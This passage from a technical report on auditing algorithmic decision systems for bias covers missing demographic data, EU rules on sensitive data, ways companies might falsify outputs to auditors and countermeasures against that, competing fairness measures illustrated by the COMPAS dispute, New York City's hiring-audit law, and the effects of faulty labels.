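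Patients with late data were older, visited more often and had more health problems, so the early figures were usually too low. The average error across all groups and measures was 2.15 percentage points. The early figure for a common diabetes test was 5.6 points too low for Hispanic patients and 5.3 points too low for White patients. Because both were too low, the errors almost cancelled out when the team compared the two groups. For that test, the error averaged 4.8 points in a group's rate and 1.3 points in the gap between two groups.

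The problem was worse in smaller areas. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points. For single practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. The study also left out roughly 900,000 patients whose race never became known or could not be read from their records, so it measures only the error from race data that was recorded late.

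Using BIFSG to fill in missing group membership did not solve the problem. Gosciak and colleagues measured how often the method gave a random member of a group a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. It did so 94% of the time for Hispanic patients but 68% for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and guessing would score 50%. Filling in the missing data this way significantly reduced the average error in estimated gaps between groups for only three of the six health measures, and it often overestimated rates for minority groups. An auditor whose group data arrives late would do better to report the share of people with no recorded group and repeat the calculation when more answers have come in.

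### What EU law permits

In the EU, an organisation also needs legal permission to use data on race, ethnicity, religion or health, which data protection law treats as special categories. Sex and age are not among them. The AI Act at first gave this permission only to providers (developers) of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems and models. The article does not require these newly covered organisations to look for bias.

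Use of the data must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and state-of-the-art security protects it, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound to confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
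- The organisation does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them access it in any other way.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

For the first condition, a company can cite the simulation by Zaccour and colleagues as evidence that synthetic records would not reveal a gap. The company can't simply rely on differentially private counts instead, because someone needs to know each person's group to produce them.

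The ban on access by other parties complicates outside audits. Article 4a names only providers and deployers, so a university or newspaper can't rely on it and would need another legal basis. The practical solution may be for the company to do the calculation itself and give the auditor counts, but the auditor then can't check them against the records. It is less clear whether the ban covers a contractor who works on the company's instructions.

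Public authorities can demand more. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies under its direct supervision to give access to their systems, and can appoint independent auditors. Companies that answer its requests with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risk a fine.

The EU's data protection authorities commented on the proposal in January 2026. The National Law Review reports that they wanted such use of sensitive data to still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final article requires strict necessity from everyone it covers, but its scope is still wide. It covers any AI system whose possible biases are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

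### Checking that the outputs are genuine

An auditor who receives outputs from a company should ask whether the public gets the same ones. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for doubt in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then removed the advertisements those searches would find. In another case, data that Meta shared with researchers contained errors that undermined published work. Facebook's algorithm also changed without notice during a study of political polarisation in 2020. Some of these problems may have been accidental, but each would have misled an auditor.

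The most direct check is to collect some outputs without the company's help. The lender's auditor could ask a few dozen borrowers for the letters they received and compare the letters with the supplied flags. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists five established methods for online platforms: reading the code, scraping public pages, running artificial accounts, acting through real users' accounts, and collecting data from volunteers. Almost all published audits use one of the last four, which show what a system does but little about why.

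*Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) checks the personal data that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube must give users on request. The researchers ran artificial accounts, logged their activity and compared the log with the platform's copy, dividing the number of entries found in both by the number found in at least one. They also requested the same account's data twice, at least a week apart. For real users, they compared how far back each person's history went. An auditor could check a lender's decision data in much the same way.

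### What private ground truth can guarantee

If the auditor can't observe genuine outputs, they may still be able to detect altered ones by using outcomes that the company doesn't know they have. The auditor also needs to know roughly how accurate a good model should be. If the supplied outputs contain many more errors than a good model would make, the company may have altered them to look fair.

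Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, work out when this test succeeds. Their proofs and experiments, like the 2026 ones discussed below, concern the gap in selection rates, which is the easiest measure to manipulate because it depends only on outputs. They prove that the outcomes must stay private, because a company that knows them can supply answers that look both fair and accurate, if such answers exist. A public benchmark therefore offers no protection against a dishonest company.

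When the outcomes are private, the chance of detection depends on the largest error that the auditor will accept from an honest model and on how much the auditor would have to change the recorded outcomes to remove the gap between groups. The chance is zero if the outcomes show no gap, and it approaches certainty as the necessary change approaches the accepted error. This result assumes that the honest model always meets the accuracy threshold, that the company changes as few answers as possible, and that every set of answers within the threshold is equally likely. The last assumption is unrealistic because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

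The team also ran simulated audits with US employment data and photographs of celebrities. Many gaps of 10 to 20 points could go undetected. When a model had to recognise whether someone was smiling, the gap that could stay hidden shrank towards zero as the auditor used more cases, up to 5,000. In the harder tasks, some of that gap remained. Altered answers stand out on an easy task, because unmanipulated models all do well on it, but they look like ordinary mistakes on a hard one. So keeping outcomes private is likely to give weaker protection in audits of loan default or reoffending, where even good models are often wrong.

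### Hiding which cases count

A company can tailor its answers only if it knows which cases the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum number of false answers needed to hide a disparity is the size of the disparity multiplied by the number of people in the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, two false answers are enough to hide one percentage point of disparity. Audits with few minority cases are therefore the easiest to manipulate.

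One remedy is for the company to label a much larger pool of cases than the auditor will examine and commit to those labels. The auditor then retrieves a random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading database entries without the owner learning which ones were read. A regulator would have to impose this procedure, but the model would not need to change.

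The auditor also includes some check cases whose genuine output they already know, perhaps from using the public service. If the company falsified *m* of *n* answers and there are *k* check cases, the chance of catching at least one false answer is:

1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

Here *q* is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check case. With 50 check cases that the company cannot recognise, the auditor has a 22% chance of catching a company that falsified 2 answers in 400, and a 92% chance if it falsified 20 in 400.

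Hiding the sample helps because the company can't know what gap the auditor will measure. To be confident of passing, it must give more false answers, so that the gap in the whole pool falls below the tolerance by a safety margin. The proof sets this margin at √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*), where *δ* is the risk of failing that the company accepts and *n* is now the size of the smaller group in the sample. With 200 people in that group and a 5% risk, the margin is 21 percentage points, which is more than the gap most auditors would tolerate. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that the required gap can then be impossible to reach. Their theorem gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass reliably, but it does not prove that a company giving fewer would fail.

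In calculations on three datasets, the procedure often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance stayed very small, even with 50 check cases, in a dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool.

Another way to hide an audit is to spread it over many organisations' ordinary requests. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which hospitals, employers or campaign groups each query a language model with their own cases and share only the counts. The counts are added together because averaging the organisations' separate gaps can give the wrong answer when their mixes of people differ. The method also works for error rates if the organisations know the true outcomes.

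Some auditors may secretly work for the company. When everyone's counts were simply added together, two dishonest auditors out of 22 were enough to make an unfair model pass. The team therefore collects the counts in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time. In tests on two datasets, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to judge. The results assume that the company can't tell audit queries from normal use, that the dishonest auditors don't coordinate with one another, and that the honest auditors' combined cases represent the people the model serves.

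Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, assume that the company can falsify answers during the audit based on what the auditor has found so far. They state that the auditor can still estimate the gap with some extra queries if the chance of falsification stays below one half. That condition fails if the company always lies about the same cases.

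### After the audit

Even if every answer was genuine, the company can replace the model the next day. Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much worse a new model could be while still giving the same answer in every audited case. Let *N* be the number of people whose result the company could change to widen the gap, *b* the number of audited cases, and *s* the size of the larger group. The possible increase in the gap is at least:

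(*N* − *b*) / *s*, or zero if *b* is larger than *N*

The lender's model leaves 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B unflagged, a gap of 30 points. The gap would widen if a new model flagged any of the 500 unflagged people in Group B or cleared any of the 200 flagged people in Group A, so *N* is 700. If the auditor had checked 300 people, even if they were chosen as well as possible, the gap could grow by (700 − 300)/1,000, or 40 points, without changing any audited answer.

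The calculation assumes that the company can build a model with any pattern of answers. When Verma and colleagues tried this with logistic regression and neural networks, the gap grew less than calculated. But only repeated audits with new cases can show whether the model in use is the one that passed.

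## Measuring the gap between groups

An auditor who has outputs, outcomes and group membership for the same people can calculate most measures of bias from four counts per group. True positives (TP) are people the model flagged who had the outcome, and false positives (FP) are people it flagged who did not. False negatives (FN) are people it did not flag who had the outcome, and true negatives (TN) are people it did not flag who did not have it. The false omission rate is the only one of the lender's rates below that this report has not already introduced.

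| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (here, the share flagged) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 50% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 33% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 10% | 20% |

The false omission rate is the share of unflagged people for whom the outcome happened anyway.

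### What each measure shows

Selection rates show whether the same share of each group gets a given result, which statisticians call statistical parity. If the lender refused everyone the model flagged, it would approve 80% of Group A and 50% of Group B, a ratio of 0.625. That gap would be the same whether or not the people refused would have repaid.

A ratio also depends on which result the auditor counts. If a fraud check clears 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of the clearance rates is 0.99, but the second group is twice as likely to be investigated. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes a free audit toolkit that divides each group's rate by that of a reference group and accepts any result between τ and 1/τ, where the user sets τ. With τ at 0.8, the accepted range is 0.8 to 1.25, so the lender's false positive ratio of 3.3 falls outside it. The ratio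 changes with the reference group, which could be the largest group, the one with the lowest rate or a historically favoured one, so the auditor should publish the rates along with the ratio.

In lending, the false positive rate is the probability that a lender turns down an applicant who would repay. When this rate differs between groups, reliable applicants in the group with the higher rate are more likely to be wrongly rejected. Which group an unequal false negative rate harms depends on what a flag leads to. If the model selects patients for extra care, ill people in the group with the higher rate are more likely to go without it. If a flag leads to a penalty, the group with the higher rate gets more leniency.

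Positive predictive value matters to the person who acts on the flag. Suppose it were 60% in Group A and 40% in Group B. A loan officer who refused every flagged applicant would be acting on weaker evidence in Group B, where 60% of the refusals would be mistakes, compared with 40% in Group A.

Calibration by group extends this comparison to every score a model can give. The hospital score was calibrated by group for cost but not for illness. The lender's model has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. Flagged borrowers default 60% of the time in both groups, but unflagged borrowers default 10% of the time in Group A and 20% in Group B. The model is therefore not calibrated by group, even though its positive predictive value is equal. On this measure, Group A is worse off. Of the 1,300 unflagged borrowers across both groups, 180 default, or about 14%. If the lender charges all of them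 an interest rate that covers a 14% risk, Group A pays for some of Group B's defaults.

COMPAS has a similar gap between women and men. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, among people the tool rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men had a new arrest within two years. A judge who reads the rating the same way for both will overestimate the risk from women. The developer offers a separate test for women, but the county ProPublica studied did not use it.

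A model with more than two scores can also have unequal positive predictive values even when it is calibrated. Suppose the lender flags anyone with a score of 40% or 80%, and borrowers in both groups default at the rate their score predicts. If Group A's flagged borrowers are split evenly between the two scores, 60% of them default. If three quarters of Group B's flagged borrowers have the 80% score, 70% of the group's flagged borrowers default. An auditor who has the scores should therefore check whether they are calibrated in each group before comparing the flags.

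### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. Its journalists matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records up to April 2016. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations.

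COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which the tool labels medium or high, as a flag. For the two largest groups, the counts were:

| | Black, flagged | Black, not flagged | White, flagged | White, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1,369 | 532 | 505 | 461 |
| No new arrest | 805 | 990 | 349 | 1,139 |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it missed 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because it was more likely to flag them wrongly and less likely to miss them.

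Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the right test was whether flagged defendants of both races were equally likely to reoffend, a criterion known as predictive parity. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirms that COMPAS roughly meets this criterion. In ProPublica's counts, 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, argued for calibration across all the scores, and COMPAS roughly passes that test as well. If anything, the small remaining differences favor Black defendants. Among defendants the tool did not flag, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants had a new arrest.

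ProPublica found that the racial gap in false alarms grew when it counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, the higher cut-off that some critics said it should have used. Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged, up from about twice as likely.

A more serious problem was that ProPublica dropped people without a new arrest if it had less than two years of records for them, but kept people with a new arrest however recently they had been scored. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the share of defendants with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affects Northpointe's preferred measure, positive predictive value, much more than ProPublica's, the false positive and false negative rates. The false positive rate uses only people with no new arrest, so the extra reoffenders don't affect it, and the false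 negative rate changes little because they resemble the other reoffenders. Positive predictive value depends on the mix of people with and without a new arrest. If the error rates stay the same and the overall base rate falls to 36.2%, the positive predictive value for all defendants falls from 61% to about 52%.

### Why the measures conflict

The conflict comes from the difference in base rates, as Chouldechova shows with an identity that links the measures. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The model catches a share 1 − FNR of the people for whom the outcome happens, so true positives make up this share of the whole group:

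TP = *p* × (1 − FNR)

Positive predictive value is the true positives' share of all flags, so for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives:

FP = *p* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides this by the share of the group for whom the outcome does not happen, which is 1 − *p*:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The result follows from the definitions alone, however the model works, so it also holds for human judgments. ProPublica's counts match it, apart from rounding.

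| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate *p* | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| *p*/(1 − *p*) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product of the last three rows | 0.448 | 0.235 |
| False positive rate from the counts | 44.8% | 23.5% |

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, only the term *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ, and the false positive rates must differ with it. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would be 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

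The lender could shift the gap to another error rate but not remove it. If the model lowered Group B's false positive rate to 10% and kept its positive predictive value at 60%, it could flag only 60 borrowers who repaid and 90 who defaulted. It would then miss 310 of Group B's 400 defaulters, or 78%, compared with 40% in Group A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for models that output probabilities, so it doesn't depend on where anyone sets the cut-off. They consider three conditions:

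- The scores are calibrated within each group. Of the people in a group who receive a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the outcome.
- People for whom the outcome happens have the same average score in both groups.
- People for whom it does not happen have the same average score in both groups.

The calibration condition is stricter than Chouldechova's because a score must correspond to the same observed rate in each group and also equal that rate.

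The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of borrowers who default and *x* the average score of those who repay. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate:

*p* = *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x*

Rearranging this gives:

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

With the lender's base rates, *x* would have to be 0.25 × (1 − *y*) in Group A and 0.67 × (1 − *y*) in Group B. But *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, so the only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means every defaulter gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets zero.

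A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates make this possible but don't guarantee it. A model could then meet the conditions by giving everybody the base rate as their score, which would be useless to a lender. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even coming close to all three conditions requires nearly perfect predictions or nearly equal base rates.

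Chouldechova's identity allows a further exception because it covers only flags, not every score. A model that never raises a false alarm has a positive predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and it can also miss the same share of actual positives in each. Suppose the lender's model flagged exactly half of the defaulters in each group and nobody else. All three rates would match, but 11% of unflagged borrowers in Group A and 25% in Group B would default, so the model would still not be calibrated. Few real models can flag people with that much certainty.

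The proofs explain why some gap must exist, but they don't show that the gap in a particular tool is harmless or as small as it could be. A more accurate model could have lower false positive rates for both groups. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, object to the popular view that unequal error rates are just an artefact of base rates, partly because the base rates in this dispute count arrests rather than offences.

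### The four-fifths rule

Much of this dispute disappears if an audit looks only at selection rates, because it then needs no outcomes at all. US employment practice has long worked this way. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, compare each group's selection rate with that of the group selected most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

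In employment, a ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. It isn't proof of unlawful discrimination, since an employer can defend a selection procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The lender's ratio of 0.625 would fall below this threshold if it were applied to loans.

The rule's federal basis is now in doubt. In June 2026, the US Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' framework conflicts with Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. The federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own regulations on 31 July, according to the employment law firm NT Lakis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also plans to rescind them. The EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according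 to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review in October. Rescinding the guidelines would not remove the formula from New York City's own rules.

### New York City's Local Law 144

*Null Compliance* (2024) calls New York City's Local Law 144 the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. The law covers private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools to make hiring or promotion decisions. They must commission an independent audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported.

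The audit calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 can publish it and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

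Eightfold's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) reports that its tool for matching candidates to jobs passed a bias audit. The tool rates each match from zero to five stars in half-star steps. Eightfold ran the tests itself in January, and the auditor, BABL AI, signed the opinion in March 2026. Women scored at or above the median 62.8% of the time and men 60.5%, a ratio of 0.96. The lowest ratio for a racial group was 0.94, for Asian candidates. When the audit combined sex and race, the lowest ratio was 0.88, for Asian women and white men compared with Hispanic women.

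These figures cover only a minority of candidates, because sex was known in 24% of records and race in 15%. The audit left out about 75 million records for unknown sex and about 86 million for unknown race. The published results don't include a scoring rate for the excluded records, although Eightfold has the scores needed to check whether those candidates differ from the rest.

The median may also be the wrong cutoff. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women score above it, but 10% of men and 5% of women get five stars. The impact ratio at the median is 1.00, but an employer that interviews only five-star candidates would select women at half the rate of men. The totals also combine many employers and jobs, which can hide gaps in individual positions, as in the pymetrics study.

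Even a complete set of scores would not show whether the tool is equally accurate for every group. For example, the tool might score 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of whom could do the job well.

| | Qualified, high score | Qualified, low score | Unqualified, high score | Unqualified, low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Women | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |

The scoring rate is 60% for both sexes, so the tool gets a perfect impact ratio. Yet it recognises every qualified man and misses 40% of the qualified women. Among women it is no better than chance, since qualified and unqualified women are equally likely to get a high score. An audit under Local Law 144 could not detect this, because the calculation does not use data on who is qualified. Eightfold is fairly open about the audit's limits. Its page describes the law's requirements as the scope of the audit and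 says that no audit can certify a model as free of bias.

Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* reports that 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted one. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 reports, covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report claimed that more than 98% of those companies use such tools. The rest may not be breaking the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and has nothing to publish if it decides the tool isn't. An outsider can't tell this apart from a violation.

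The city has done little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city promised improvements. The law firm WilmerHale, in its November note *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects the responsible agency to become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff under a new commissioner. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees but does not add outcomes to the audit.

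### Choosing a measure

An auditor who does have outcome data can start by considering what happens to the people a model flags. Saleiro and colleagues recommend concentrating on false positives if the action could hurt people, as with a fine or a refused loan, and on false negatives if it mainly helps them, as with housing assistance. That leaves two measures in each case. For a harmful action, they are the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, which is one minus the positive predictive value. The lender's groups differ by 23 percentage points on one and not at all on the other, so the auditor still has to decide which measure matters more.

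Supporters of calibration start from the costs of mistakes. If someone's risk is *r*, flagging them is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing them is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

*r* × cost of a miss > (1 − *r*) × cost of a false alarm

This means flagging everyone whose risk exceeds:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Chouldechova cites estimates that in criminal justice a miss is from 2.6 times to more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold would then be 28% for the lowest estimate and 6% or less for the highest. If the harms are the same for every group, the threshold is too. That shared threshold works only if a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group.

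Equalising error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group. The lender would have to approve some members of Group B at a risk level at which it refuses members of Group A, or refuse some members of Group A whom it now considers safe. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off in pretrial release decisions. Using the Broward County data, they found that the loss of public safety could be large.

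A group's false positive rate can also change when the model treats everyone as it did before. Suppose 600 more people from Group B apply to the lender, all very safe borrowers, and the model flags none of them. Group B's false positive rate falls from 33% to 17%, but the lender still turns down the same 200 reliable borrowers. Police could lower a risk tool's false positive rate in the same way, by arresting more people who pose no risk.

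Calibration has a weakness at least as serious. A model that gave every member of Group A a 20% risk of default and every member of Group B a 40% risk would be perfectly calibrated. A lender with a 30% threshold would then approve everyone in Group A and refuse everyone in Group B, including the 600 who would repay. A lender that wanted to exclude Group B could get a similar result by ignoring any information that distinguishes the group's good borrowers from its bad ones. The false positive rates, 0% for Group A and 100% for Group B, would reveal the problem.

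The main argument for comparing error rates is that errors can penalize people who did nothing to deserve it. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule in which a high score brings a longer sentence. The average difference in sentence between two groups is then the extra time multiplied by the difference in the share of each group with a high score. If a high score added ten months, ProPublica's rates imply that Black defendants with no later arrest would serve about two months more on average than white defendants with no later arrest. Equal positive predictive values would not remove this difference. The argument is weaker where a high score brings help. Chouldechova mentions a federal tool meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, where a false positive may do the person little harm or even benefit them.

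The false positive rate matters most when judging the lender's refusals, because the loan officer never sees the harm to a reliable borrower who is refused. Calibration matters more if the lender uses the scores to set interest rates. An auditor should report both, along with the base rates, so readers can see how much of the gap any imperfect model would have. As with the outcome, it helps to choose the main measure before seeing the results.

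Both sides' calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that this exaggerates the losses from making a model fairer. If arrest records overstate the risk from Black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores may make a model less accurate at predicting arrests but more accurate at predicting violent crime. In that case, a single threshold would treat equally dangerous people differently, even if the scores were perfectly calibrated to arrests.

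## Testing whether faulty labels could explain the result

The lender's auditor found that the model flagged 10% of the reliable borrowers in Group A and 33% of those in Group B. These figures depend on the lender's record of who defaulted. Mistakes in that record may make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

Each recorded outcome or answer is called a label, and wrong labels are common. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) cites a check of 1,000 random entries in Google's dataset of comments labelled by emotion. The check found that 30% were mislabelled.

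### Random errors and errors that differ by group

Suppose a clerk entered one in ten outcomes wrongly, recording some defaults as repayments and some repayments as defaults. Suppose also that the mistakes were unrelated to the borrower's group or the model's flag.

| Measure | Group A, true | Group A, recorded | Group B, true | Group B, recorded | True gap | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
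| False omission rate | 10% | 18% | 20% | 26% | 10 points | 8 points |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 58% | 60% | 58% | 0 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 11% | 33% | 36% | 23 points | 25 points |
| False negative rate | 40% | 55% | 25% | 31% | 15 points | 24 points |

The false omission rate and the positive predictive value are shares of the people the model passed or flagged, and random mistakes pull such shares towards 50% in both groups. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, then:

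recorded gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap

The gap shrinks by a fifth when one label in ten is wrong. Epidemiologists call this pattern non-differential misclassification. According to *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for the EU's food safety authority, random mistakes about who was exposed to a hazard usually make its effect look smaller.

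False positive and false negative rates are an exception because each is calculated among people with the same recorded outcome, and the two groups have different base rates. In Group A, 800 people repaid, and the clerk wrongly recorded 80 of them as defaulters, so only 180 of the 260 recorded defaulters are real. The model had flagged few of those 80, so it appears to have missed many more defaults than it did. In Group B, only 60 of the 420 recorded defaulters are false, so the false negative rate rises less. Random errors therefore narrow the gap between groups in most measures, but they can widen a gap in error rates when the outcome is much rarer in one group.

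Faulty labels can also affect small groups more. Adebayo and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random without changing the trained models. On every dataset, the calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. In an income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%.

Errors that are more common in one group are a bigger problem. Suppose the lender records a default only when it sends the debt to a collector, which it does less often in Group B. It never records a default by mistake, and the omissions are unrelated to the model's flags. Then, in each group:

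recorded positive predictive value = share of defaults recorded × true positive predictive value

If the true default rate is 60% in both groups, but the record contains all of Group A's defaults and only four in five of Group B's, Group B's rate will appear to be 48%, creating a false gap. If Group B's true rate were 75%, the same omissions would make it look like 60% and hide a real gap. If the record contained only two in three of Group B's defaults, the 75% would look like 50%, and Group B would appear to default less often than Group A when it actually defaults more often.

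The simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* also show that the effect of labeling errors depends on their direction. When records missed the same share of infections in vaccinated and unvaccinated people, the estimated effect of the vaccine was almost right. When they caught 97.5% of infections among vaccinated people and 92.5% among the unvaccinated, the vaccine looked less effective than it was. Swapping the two figures made it look more effective than it was. But when the records also counted one in 100 uninfected people as infected, the vaccine in every scenario looked less effective than it was.

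Omissions affect some measures more than others. If a record misses defaults at random, the ones it contains are still a fair sample, so the false negative rate stays the same. Group B's rate is still 25% when one in five of its defaults is missing. But its false positive rate rises from 33% to 38%, because the missing defaulters are counted as people who repaid, and the model flagged most of them. If the record instead listed some repayments as defaults at random, the false positive rate would stay the same and the false negative rate would change.

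Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, study models trained on data that wrongly mark some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They prove that a model trained to select both groups at the same rate, or to accept the same share of qualified people from each, still does so on the true labels, but a model trained to equalise false positive rates does not. The proof assumes that the share of qualified people with a wrong label is the same at every score. A model can therefore meet a fairness requirement on the recorded labels while violating it on the true ones, as *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns.

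### Transcribers who corrected the speakers

In *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, Mishra and Gorana (2021) set out to test whether speech recognition works equally well for rural and urban Indians. They were following a well-known American audit in which five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. They recorded 112 high school and college students, who all spoke English as a second language, and ran the recordings through systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

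The ground truth was a human transcript. The word error rate counts the changes needed to turn that transcript into the machine's:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) / words in the human transcript

The team hired freelance transcribers whose education was similar to that of the people Indian labelling firms employ. Measured against these transcribers' raw transcripts, the systems made many more errors on rural speakers than on urban speakers. The researchers then corrected the transcripts. They first restored the speaker's wording where a transcriber had fixed the grammar, paraphrased or shortened a sentence. Then they added back filler words such as "umm" and words the speaker had broken off. After these corrections, the rural-urban gap disappeared, and all three systems had an error rate close to 0.1, which Mishra and Gorana give as the industry's recommended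 benchmark.

The rural students made more grammatical mistakes than the urban students, and the transcribers, who were urban, corrected them even though the researchers had told them not to. Suppose a student says "he go to the school", and the transcriber writes "he goes to school". A system that captures the student's words perfectly would be scored as substituting one word and inserting another in a four-word transcript, a word error rate of 50%. Once the transcripts were accurate, the systems' scores improved only for the rural speakers.

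This shows that giving instructions is not enough to prevent this kind of error. Someone has to compare the labels with the recordings, preferably without seeing the machine's output, because a checker who copied its words would also shrink the gap. Whether the American gap was also an artefact depends on how its transcribers worked.

The correct transcript also depends on its use. A company that wants tidy meeting notes might prefer the corrected grammar. But then it should judge every speaker's transcript by that standard, and it would be testing how well a system edits as well as how accurately it recognizes speech.

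### Labels made by another model

Medical segmentation models outline a structure in a scan, such as a tumour or a vertebra. It takes experts a long time to draw these outlines, so many datasets combine a small number of gold labels, which experts made or checked, with a larger number of silver labels, which a machine made. An auditor usually compares the model's outline with the label using the Dice score:

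Dice = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of points inside both outlines, FP is the number inside only the model's outline, and FN is the number inside only the label's outline. A score of 1 means the outlines are identical.

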